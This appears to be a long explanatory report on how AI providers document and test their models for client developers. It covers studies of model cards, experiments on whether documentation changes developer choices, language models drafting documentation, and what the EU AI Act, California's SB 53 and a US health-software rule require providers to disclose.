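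Providers sometimes apply the security objection too broadly. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models' weights from theft, even though one might expect secrecy there. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that describing such measures in general terms reduces security little, if at all. But providers are right to withhold details that would let a stranger carry out an attack, and clients have to accept a less complete account in those cases.

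Lawyers' concerns about legal exposure are harder to answer because they are sometimes justified. One developer told Tang and colleagues that some of his training data was copyrighted and that distributing it could cause legal trouble. Developers in that position might publish a dataset's size but withhold details that would reveal a violation. Publishing a known risk may also make it easier for an injured customer to prove that the provider knew about it.

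Staying silent has legal risks too, since a customer may claim that the provider misled her, and a specific warning can help the provider's defence. Many providers give only a vague warning, which may not help users much. In the audit of 32,111 cards, 11.6% of all limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figure was 89.2%.

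Another objection to disclosure is that publishing a test's questions ruins it, because providers can train on them. Most other facts about a test don't carry this risk. A provider can keep the questions private and still describe the tasks, scoring rules, number of attempts and reasons for the metric. ARC-AGI-1 works roughly like this. Anthropic trained on its public puzzles, but the score on the semi-private ones remained informative.

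When a company keeps its test questions private, outsiders can't repeat the test. A company gets no credit for reproducibility in the Index unless it publishes both code and prompts, so a company with a sound private test scores the same on this measure as one with a careless test. An independent organisation that holds the questions and tests every company's model would solve much of this problem.

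Finally, longer documents may leave readers knowing less. The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* says that even its writer, who had worked through several earlier cards, skipped parts of this one. One developer in the study by Tang and colleagues disliked reading a very long page to learn what a model does, and preferred to experiment with the model. In a document as long as the Fable 5 card, a provider could disclose an awkward result where readers could easily miss it.

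Providers usually publish a short document that links to a long one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* summarises the main safety results and directs readers to the full system card. It states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, but states this without giving a rate for either model. A developer deciding whether to add her own filter needs to know how often Astra still responds unsafely.

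None of these replies would help with a dishonest provider, as Mitchell and colleagues admitted when they proposed model cards. Specific claims are at least easier to check, and a change log shows when a provider revises one. All the companies in the Index published a change log for their model.

### Can software write the documentation?

If cost is the main obstacle, a language model could write the documentation. Toma and colleagues tested this on the same 48 models by giving a language model each model's files, including its research paper if there was one, and having it fill in the template. A jury of other language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. The other 22 averaged 1.4 incorrect sections out of more than 30.

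These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't check the jury's verdicts by hand. About 60% of the errors involved a mismatch with the source, such as the wrong dataset size. Some of these mistakes began with the providers. The generated card for Whisper, a speech recognition model, took a technical setting from the paper that differed from the one in the model's configuration file. Software that writes documentation from contradictory files can hide the contradiction, but reporting it would be more useful.

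About 23% of the errors were claims that the sources didn't support. For two image generators, the software speculated about how the developers had used datasets or evaluation metrics. Unsupported claims are especially dangerous when they explain why someone did something. Suppose the toxicity classifier's files contain a threshold of 0.8 that an engineer copied from an older project. A language model could write, "The threshold of 0.8 was chosen to avoid hiding harmless comments." This sounds sensible and no file contradicts it, so a client who shares that priority might keep the threshold without testing it. If the documentation had given no reason, she would have asked for one.

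So far, the evidence suggests that language models don't always invent reasons when they have none. The original writers left out the reason for the test data in 29 of the 48 cards, and the software left it out in 21. Most of the extra reasons probably came from the research papers. Twenty-six of the models had a paper, and when the researchers withheld it from the software, the software left this section blank for 25 of them. The software can evidently find a reason recorded elsewhere and put it where a client will see it, but only if someone has written that reason down.

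Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, tested ten language models on a larger scale, with 2,541 sets of documents. The language models had to write cards for AI models and datasets from the research papers alone. The best of them wrote accurate model cards, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for quality, but omitted 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Across all ten, the cards were fairly complete on explicit details such as performance metrics, but much less complete on abstract subjects such as ethical considerations.

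Language models also wrote the reference cards, and people checked only a sample of them, so the scores partly measure how well one language model agrees with others. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a generated card as a draft for an expert to review. The review should focus on the reasons, because often only the expert knows whether they are true.

Another kind of automation, which records facts as they arise, carries less risk. In the audit of 32,111 cards, tools that had helped to build the models automatically filled in about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Such tools could record test details in the same way. If the developer gives no reason for choosing a metric, the card should read "No reason recorded".

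The other is to reorganise existing documentation, which would help with those 947 section names. When Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange the 48 cards, it misplaced material in only 1.9% of sections and lost 4.5% of the individual pieces of information in a typical card. It also added or misread something in about 10% of sections, mostly descriptive ones such as those on intended users. A client could use the same method to line up the cards of three competing classifiers and see which lack a test set, a threshold or a reason. She would need to check the originals before concluding that a provider had left something out.

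## Does fuller documentation change what developers do?

If the provider of the toxicity classifier replaced a page of usage instructions with a full account of its tests, more developers might use the classifier (adoption) and interpret its scores correctly (understanding). They might set a threshold that suits their site, or reject the classifier because no threshold does (choice). Their sites might also hide fewer harmless comments and miss less abuse (failures in use).

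Documentation can affect whether developers adopt a model, understand its scores and use it where it works well, and any of these can happen without the others. A developer might pick a model because its documentation looks professional, then misread the scores and use it where it works badly. Most studies measure adoption or readers' opinions, which are easy to measure but are weak evidence of whether anyone made a better decision.

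### The download experiment

The best evidence on adoption comes from an experiment on Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues chose 42 models from the site's 5,000 most downloaded. Each had no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for the 42 models. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week, then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

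Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards. If downloads rose by 10% with new cards and by 4% without them, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points. The researchers divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average and fitted this equation:

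downloads = β0 + β1 × (new-card group) + β2 × (after) + β3 × (new-card group, after)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. β1 is any difference between the groups at the start, β2 is the change they shared, and β3 is the extra change in the group with new cards, which is the estimated effect. The method assumes both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the new cards.

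The two batches gave very different results (95% intervals in brackets):

| Change in weekly downloads | First batch (26 models) | Second batch (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with new cards | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) |
| Comparison models | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) | No significant change |

The new cards made no visible difference to downloads in the first batch. In the second, downloads rose significantly more than in the comparison group (p = 0.01). Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the first batch's comparison models rose slightly.

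The estimated overall increase in downloads depends on how one combines the batches. It is about 12% if all 42 models count equally, but about 3% if the more precise batch counts for more, as is usual when combining studies. The cards may well have attracted some users, but it is unclear from this experiment how many.

Even a reliable 29% rise in downloads wouldn't show that developers had made better decisions. One automated system can download the same model many times, and a person can download a model and never use it. A card that discloses a model's limits should also deter some downloads. If the developer of the gardening forum learns that about 85% of the classifier's flags would be wrong on her site, she may look for something else.

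The experiment also changed each card as a whole, so readers might have responded to the evaluation results, to a clear description of the task, or just to signs that someone had put care into the page.

### Popular models and public applications

Studies that compare existing models have the same difficulty separating one part of a card from another. *Learning From the Best* (2026) looks for the features that popular Hugging Face models share. Of the 18 popular cards its researchers read, 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. But the 31 features in the study's main analysis cover things like a card's length and whether it has links or code, so the analysis can't distinguish a card that explains limits from one that is merely long.

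Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, came closer to measuring real use by counting the models listed in Hugging Face Spaces, which are public demonstrations and small applications. Creators of Spaces can list the models they use. Of the 2.56 million models on the site in February 2026, only 57,414 (2.24%) appeared in at least one Space's list. In most years, more than 90% of the links between models and Spaces involved a Space by someone other than the model's publisher, so most links did not come from providers advertising their own work.

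Wang and colleagues gave each model a "readiness" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for a stated task, software library and licence. Models with higher scores were more likely to appear in a Space, even after the researchers adjusted for downloads, likes and reuse in other models. This is evidence that basic documentation and use are correlated. But the three points cover facts and usage instructions, so a model could earn all of them with no published test results.

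The direction of causation is also unclear, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A publisher may fill in the licence only after people start using the model, or a careful team may produce both good models and good labels. A Space is also often a demonstration, so its creator has little to lose if the model makes mistakes.

### Can prompting make providers write more?

An expert wrote the cards for the download experiment, but normally a model's developers have to write them, and giving developers a template doesn't ensure that they will fill it in. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the template by Mitchell and colleagues. The sample had 50 cards from Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 from GitHub, and 30 ordinary GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards.

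The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the ordinary GitHub pages, even though the site calls its pages model cards and teaches people how to write them. Companies and GitHub users who had chosen the format themselves did better, particularly on unsuitable uses and test results, but they may already have been more committed to documentation. One of the best cards, for an NVIDIA model that detects people and bags, lists conditions in which the model may fail, such as darkness, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and objects more than 20% hidden.

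Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML to prompt people during development. It displays the template beside the developer's code, explains each section, links to good examples and warns about empty sections before the developer exports the card. In their lab study, eight of the 16 participants had the tool. Everyone received a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the card. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card to match.

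Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. Even if the tool had no effect, there would be a 10% chance that all three would be in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until near the end of the session.

DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the original card and the code. The group with the tool corrected 9 of a possible 24, and the group without it corrected 10. The group without DocML also focused more on evaluation, including the metrics and test data. With so little time, a prompt to write about one subject probably takes attention from another. A client developer trying to set a threshold might have preferred the cards written without the tool. A prompt such as "Why this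 metric?" might have produced more reasons, but DocML's test can't confirm that.

Another small experiment found no benefit from prompting. Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020), in *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, asked 19 data scientists to write one section of a FactSheet about a model they had recently finished. The imagined reader had worked in data science for six months. Seven writers had no extra help, six saw example FactSheets, and six first answered questions about what the reader would need to know. Three experts graded the sections, and the grades did not differ significantly between the groups.

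With six or seven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. But what participants wrote shows how hard the task is. When asked for the performance metrics of a model that plays blackjack, one participant described how the training method worked and gave no score.

### Do readers understand what they read?

The clearest evidence that readers misunderstand model cards comes from *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 20 analysts, who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it, to think aloud while reading a model card from Hugging Face. The model judged whether a text was positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what it did. Four thought it did some general kind of text classification, and one mistook the dataset's name for the model's.

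The analysts then tried an interactive version. It opened with a short summary in plain language, defined its terms, and let them test their own sentences or see results for different groups. It also warned them when a group was too small for a reliable result. Eighteen of the 20 found this version easier to read and understand.

But all 20 had seen the standard card first, so they had already spent time working out what the model was. They also saw a demonstration of the new card before using it. The interactive version was probably still better, because it addressed what had confused them, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from practice or which change helped most. Several of the most useful changes, such as the summary and the warnings, would work just as well on an ordinary page.

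Some readers did use information about the tests to interpret the results. In an earlier round with ten experts, one thought a model performed well for a particular group, but changed their mind after noticing how few examples there were. One of the 20 analysts was wary of any card that reported only one metric, suspecting that "they just picked that up because that's what looks good". Explaining the choice of metric might have eased that suspicion, but the study didn't test this.

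Readers' ratings are a weaker measure of understanding. In the 2020 paper, Piorkowski and colleagues also had 35 people with experience building models rate sections of six published IBM FactSheets. Their 125 assessments each covered nine qualities, such as clarity, completeness and supporting evidence. For three of the models, the section on conditions in which the model performs poorly averaged below zero for evidence, on a scale from −2 to 2. The lowest average was −1.4, for a model that detects the sentiment of a text.

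The averages each come from only a few people, but they suggest that experienced readers notice when a provider states a limit without backing it up. The study didn't check whether readers had understood the sections they rated highly. A reader can find a sentence about precision clear and still assume that the figure applies to her own site.

A case study in healthcare shows how far satisfaction and understanding can diverge. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) followed an organisation that spent three months writing FactSheets for four models. The study included 17 interviews with 16 people, ten of them readers of the two finished FactSheets. One FactSheet covered models that help investigators find insurance rules relevant to fraud, and the other covered a model that predicts the risk of death during a hospital stay.

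Readers gave the FactSheets high marks for every quality, and nine of the ten preferred them to the documentation they had used before. But when interviewers asked what was missing, three of the ten wanted help interpreting the metrics, a need the ratings had not revealed. One business analyst thought he understood the scores but had trouble relating them to the problem he was trying to solve. He asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?"

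The readers were colleagues or close contacts of the writers, and the researchers were assessing a method they had helped to devise, so the high marks may be generous. The readers' complaints are more convincing for the same reason. Writing the FactSheets took each team member between 6 and 24 hours, including meetings. One team tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers and then had to rewrite much of its draft. This suggests that real readers may be more useful to a writer than an imagined one such as Carmen, but one team's experience doesn't prove it.

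### Noticing a problem

Only one of these studies randomly assigned readers to work with or without a document and observed them as they worked. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a facial recognition system for a chain of jewellery stores. The stores wanted to identify repeat thieves and, later, suspicious behaviour. Every engineer received a project description and 171 photographs of faces, mostly of white men. Eleven also received a datasheet, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male and that the people in them might not have consented to their use.

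The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 15% of the time, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of an effect.

The result is more convincing because four of the seven engineers raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. Another engineer joked through much of the document and dismissed parts of it as irrelevant, until he reached a question about whether anyone had analysed how the dataset's use would affect the people in the photographs, and saw that the answer was no. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," he said, and he began to think beyond the technical task. Providers may hesitate to publish a bare "No, we haven't tested this", but in this case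 that kind of answer made the reader stop and think.

Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, which is encouraging. But they were taking part in a study, with the document in front of them and no other work to do, and a developer with a deadline may behave differently. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups were probably more alert than usual to racial bias and policing.

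Boyd measured whether engineers noticed and thought about problems, but they made few final decisions in the time available. The datasheet also described training data, not the performance of a finished model. So the experiment suggests that documentation can draw attention to a limit, but it can't show that an engineer who notices one will build a better system.

### Do developers choose better models?

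*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared models' documentation with their performance and found that good documentation isn't a reliable sign of a good model. Among models with similarly full documentation, some performed well and others didn't. To choose well, developers therefore have to use the information in the documentation, and studies so far don't show whether they do.

None of them isolates the effect of stated reasons. Nor has any experiment from 2025 or 2026 come to light in which developers chose between models with and without evaluation details or reasons for metrics. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. It needs a choice in which the headline figure points to the wrong model, such as this one:

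| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test set that is half toxic | 92.5% | 84.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Toxic comments missed on the forum | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless comments hidden on the forum | 495 | About 50 |

The last two rows, which participants wouldn't see, are for 10,000 comments on a gardening forum where 1% are toxic. A is better by accuracy, but B is better for the forum unless missing a toxic comment is more than about 22 times as bad as hiding a harmless one. The researchers would tell participants how common toxic comments are and that missing one is, say, five times as bad as hiding a harmless one, so that the choice has a right answer.

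Every participant would see the first three rows and the usage instructions. The researchers would then assign each one at random to one of four versions of the documentation:

- **No reason:** nothing further.
- **Full reason:** "We made half of the test comments toxic so that we could measure recall reliably. On a site with few toxic comments, accuracy on this test is a poor guide, and the false positive rate matters more."
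- **Empty reason:** "We report accuracy because it is the industry standard."
- **Unrelated text:** a passage about the model's design, as long as the full reason.

If the full reason worked better than the unrelated text, its content would be the cause, not its length. The empty reason would test whether any explanation makes developers more confident, even one that doesn't help them choose. Two of the analysts in Crisan's study similarly worried that ethical and safety guidance could give readers a false sense of security.

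The researchers should record which classifier each developer picks, how confident she is, and how many wrong flags she expects on the forum. Her estimate of wrong flags would distinguish understanding from a lucky guess. Half of each group could also get 300 labelled comments from the forum to run their own tests, since most developers test models anyway. If developers with the comments chose B just as often without the reason as with it, the reason would mainly help people who can't test or don't have time.

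This would need far more participants than the studies so far. Boyd had 23, and Bhat and colleagues had 16. If half of the developers chose correctly without the reason and 65% did with it, the researchers would need about 170 people for each of the four versions, or 680 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Fewer failures in use

Choosing the better classifier in a study doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on a real site. The documentation may be wrong about how well the model works. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research on model reuse that found a significant gap between providers' claims and performance in independent deployments. Even a developer who interprets such a claim correctly could be disappointed by the model's performance. She might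 also understand a limit but be unable to act on it, because her employer has already signed the contract or has nobody to review flagged comments.

Measuring failures would require a trial with real clients. A provider could offer its new documentation to a random half of the developers who sign up, keep the old version for the rest, and follow both groups for six months. The provider can't see which threshold a client uses or which hidden comments were harmless, so clients would have to share a sample of their moderators' decisions. Clients who agreed might be more careful than most, so the measured benefit could be smaller than the benefit to other clients.

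Some providers would object to withholding useful information from half of their clients. They could instead release it to a few clients at a time and compare those who have it with those still waiting. Liang and colleagues' method would work here too, with wrongly hidden comments as the outcome instead of downloads.

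## What does the law require providers to tell client developers?

The law mostly doesn't entitle client developers to know how a provider tested its model. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which require some companies to record evaluation results and justify their metrics. But companies owe most of this information to public authorities, and the list of what they must give client developers includes neither the results nor the justifications.

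A client developer should check whether a documentation law requires the provider to share evaluation results, whether it requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics, and whether this information must go to client developers or only to an authority.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A high-risk system is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or law enforcement, or as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation, such as an employer, that uses a finished system.

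| Part of the Act | Evaluation results | Reasons for metrics | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XII (general-purpose models) | Not listed | Not listed | Client developers |
| Annex XI (general-purpose models) | Listed only for models with "systemic risk" | Not listed | Authorities, on request |
| Article 13 (high-risk systems) | Yes | No | Deployers |
| Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Yes, with signed test reports | Yes | Authorities and certification bodies |

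According to the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give client developers enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which are mostly usage instructions and facts such as the intended tasks, the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum input size and the tools needed to integrate the model.

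The only item in Annex XII about testing is information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including where the data came from and how the provider curated them. A provider could therefore tell a client where it got its test questions but not how many the model answered correctly.

A client developer can reasonably argue that the provider owes her more than the items in Annex XII. The annex is only a minimum, and it is hard to have a good understanding of a model's limitations without any test results. A provider that knew its model did much worse on the later pages of long contracts, and withheld those results, would arguably breach the general duty even if it had covered every item in the annex. But the Act doesn't define "a good understanding", and it lets providers protect trade secrets, so the provider could reply that "performance may decline on long documents" is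 enough. The client therefore has no clear right to the actual figures.

Authorities can get more information than client developers, because Article 53 requires the provider to document its testing process and evaluation results for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. However, the detailed list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* mentions evaluation results only in the section on models with systemic risk, not in the section that applies to every model. Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. For these models, the provider must describe its evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics, and how it identified the model's limitations.

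Annex XI also requires providers to give their reasons for key design choices in the model and its training, but not for their choice of metrics. So a leading provider could give even the AI Office a full set of scores without explaining why it chose those tests.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. The Code includes a *Model Documentation Form* that marks who should receive each item. Providers should give client developers the items marked for them without waiting for a request, while authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks.

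The law firm AKD lists the form's topics in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They run from general information and licences to training data and energy consumption, and none of them is evaluation results. The division between readers broadly follows the two annexes:

| Client developers and authorities | Authorities only |
|---|---|
| Release date, licence and ways of getting the model | How the provider trained the model, and why it made its main design choices |
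| Types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | How the provider obtained and selected its data |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Computing power used in training |
| Types and sources of data | Energy consumption |

Client developers also receive instructions for integrating the model. According to the compliance company Dastra, the form asks how and why the provider made key design choices in training, and recommends an answer of 200 words. But that answer goes to the authorities, not to client developers, and it doesn't cover the tests.

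The Code's *Transparency Chapter* leaves the part of Annex XI on evaluating models with systemic risk to a separate chapter on safety and security, which mainly governs what providers report to the AI Office.

Measure 1.2 may be the most useful part of the Code for a client developer, because it lets her ask for more than the form contains. Signatories agree to supply, normally within 14 days, further information she needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to her product. A developer whose product summarises leases could ask which tests support the warning about long documents and how long the test documents were. The provider can still refuse on grounds of confidentiality, and the commitment binds only companies that signed this chapter. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

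### Reasons that only an authority reads

The rules for high-risk systems require information closer to what a model card contains. Under *Article 13*, the instructions for use given to deployers must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They don't have to explain why the metrics were chosen.

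Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. It tests the software on 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable candidates. The software accepts 40 of the suitable candidates and 20 of the unsuitable ones, so it classifies 920 applications correctly and its accuracy is 92%. But it also rejects 60% of the suitable ones. An employer who read only the 92% in the instructions might think the software was good at finding suitable candidates.

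The company would have to defend that metric in its technical file, which shows whether a high-risk system complies with the Act. *Annex IV* requires the file to describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics" for the specific system. This is the Act's clearest requirement to justify a choice of metric, and 92% accuracy would be hard to defend for software that rejects most suitable candidates. The file must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. But the file is for authorities and product certification bodies, so the employer has no general right to read it.

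The company may be a client developer that built its software on someone else's language model. It would then have to justify its own metrics to an authority, although Annex XII doesn't require the model's provider to reveal which metrics it used. This is partly sensible, because the provider can't know which errors matter most in hiring, and the company can test the finished software on real applications. But if the company tested it on a public set of applications, only the provider could say whether the model had been trained on them.

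Article 25 is meant to help with this by requiring the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance it needs to comply. The agreement could include the model's evaluation results, but the Act leaves the details to the parties. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, one firm might build a model, a second might adapt it, and a cloud service might then rent it to the company. The company would then need information from firms with which it has no contract.

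Another part of Article 25 applies when a client turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the client about "known limitations and failure modes", where relevant, and give the client access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a provider to tell a client where its product stops being reliable. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so providers have a reason to include that in their terms.

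The Act gives the developer with the comment section no right to an account of the toxicity classifier's tests. The classifier performs one task, so it isn't a general-purpose model, and moderating comments on a news site isn't on the list of high-risk purposes. If she instead turned the classifier into a tool that helped managers judge their employees' behaviour, it could become high-risk, and the provider might then have to tell her what it knew about the classifier's failures.

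### What applies in December 2026

Even the limited rights in the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Instructions, technical file and supplier agreements for uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
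| The same for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, so until a standard defines that level, each company has to work out what it means for its own product.

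The Omnibus also added AI models by name to the supplies that need a written agreement under Article 25, and it made breaches of that article punishable by fines. Parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a general-purpose model from the written agreement, though it does exempt other free tools and components. So once the article applies, a company building hiring software will have a stronger basis for demanding information from its model's provider.

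Smaller companies will be able to complete the technical file using a simplified form that the Commission must create. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) concludes that this doesn't remove many of the substantive requirements. These companies should therefore still have to explain why their metrics are appropriate, but how much they explain will depend largely on whether the form leaves room for more than a one-line answer.

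Products already on the market have longer to comply. If a company starts selling its hiring software in November 2027, the new rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. An employer could still be using that software in 2030 without ever having received the instructions Article 13 requires. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

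The Omnibus did not amend Article 13, Article 53, or Annexes IV, XI and XII. Providers still have to justify their metrics only to authorities, and the list of what they must tell client developers still does not include evaluation results.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The state laws that come closest require companies to publish information, which client developers can then read. These laws cover only the largest models and the most severe risks.

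California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on use. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

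A client developer can learn from these summaries whether a company has checked if its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not how often the model misreads a receipt. SB 53 doesn't require model developers to justify their metrics. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and since its 2026 amendments it has closely followed California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it doesn't yet require providers to tell client developers anything.

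A federal rule on health software requires companies to tell clients much more about ordinary performance. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified medical records software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended use, its known limitations, and its performance on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere. They also cover who carried out any external test and how the company monitors the tool over time.

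| | Evaluation results | Reasons for metrics | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | For catastrophic risks only | No | The public |
| Health software rule | Yes, for validity and fairness | No | Users of the software, such as hospitals |

If this rule had existed when Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, hospitals could have seen whether anyone had tested the model on outside data. They might still have missed the most important limit, because none of the attributes directly covers how the company defined the start of sepsis. A company could report a high AUC without explaining that it had counted scores from after doctors began treatment, and that explanation would have helped hospitals more than another metric.

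In December 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the source attributes from the rule as part of a wider plan to cut requirements for health software. The public could comment until the end of February 2026. The attributes remain mandatory unless a final rule removes them, so a hospital buying a predictive tool should check the current rule and also ask for the information in its contract.

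### A voluntary standard

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with comments from the public. It then offers them to private standards organisations, which can revise and adopt them as voluntary standards. The first topics included testing and evaluation, and the documentation of datasets and models, for which NIST released an extended outline the same year.

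A zero draft doesn't oblige a provider to disclose anything. But a finished standard could give providers and clients common definitions, which model documentation has lacked since Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. A hospital could then require "documentation according to this standard" in a contract instead of writing its own list of questions. This would help with metrics only if the standard required providers to explain why they chose their metrics as well as name them. Otherwise, providers could comply and still leave clients guessing why they preferred accuracy to recall.

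### Should disclosure be mandatory?

One argument for a legal duty is that honest providers can be at a disadvantage when disclosure is voluntary. Suppose one provider reports that its toxicity classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments, while a competitor advertises 98% accuracy and publishes nothing else. The first may lose customers even if its classifier is better. If both had to publish their false positive rates, neither would lose customers for being the only one to disclose. Few of the companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published enough for an outsider to check their scores, so competition alone hasn't solved this problem.

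People affected by a model also have no part in the sale. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software can't negotiate with the company that made it or with the provider of its underlying model. The employer might be satisfied with software that saves time, even if it misses many good applicants. A legal duty can protect applicants when neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to consider them.

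Critics usually object to the burden on companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly postpone the demands. That criticism of the delay is fair, but the objection concerns all the rules for high-risk systems, which cover far more than documentation. It is a weaker objection to requiring a short explanation of tests that a provider has already run.

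Even a short documentation requirement is harder on small providers, because writing an explanation takes about as long for five clients as for 1,000. If it takes 40 hours, the provider with 1,000 clients spends 2.4 minutes per client, while the one with five spends eight hours per client. A sensible rule would let small providers write "We have not tested this" without penalty, so that they would have to be honest about their tests but wouldn't have to run new ones.

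Open-source providers have an even better case for an exemption, since many earn nothing from their models and might stop releasing them if they had to document them fully. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. In return, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, but it doesn't have to explain how it tested the model. A client can partly make up for this by testing the model herself.

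Mandatory explanations can also turn into boilerplate. A company asked to explain why its metrics are appropriate could write that they are widely used in the industry, and an overworked authority might accept that. But a law that named the metrics would be worse. If legislators had required SWE-bench Verified scores in 2024, providers would have had to keep reporting them in 2026, after OpenAI had shown that the test was badly flawed. Annex IV avoids this by letting companies choose their metrics and requiring them to explain the choice.

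Giving the reasons only to authorities works reasonably well for a system with one purpose, because authorities can keep trade secrets and may employ people who can recognise a poor metric. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the authority doesn't know what each client is building. An official at the AI Office could find a provider's tests of long documents adequate without knowing that a client plans to use the model on scanned leases.

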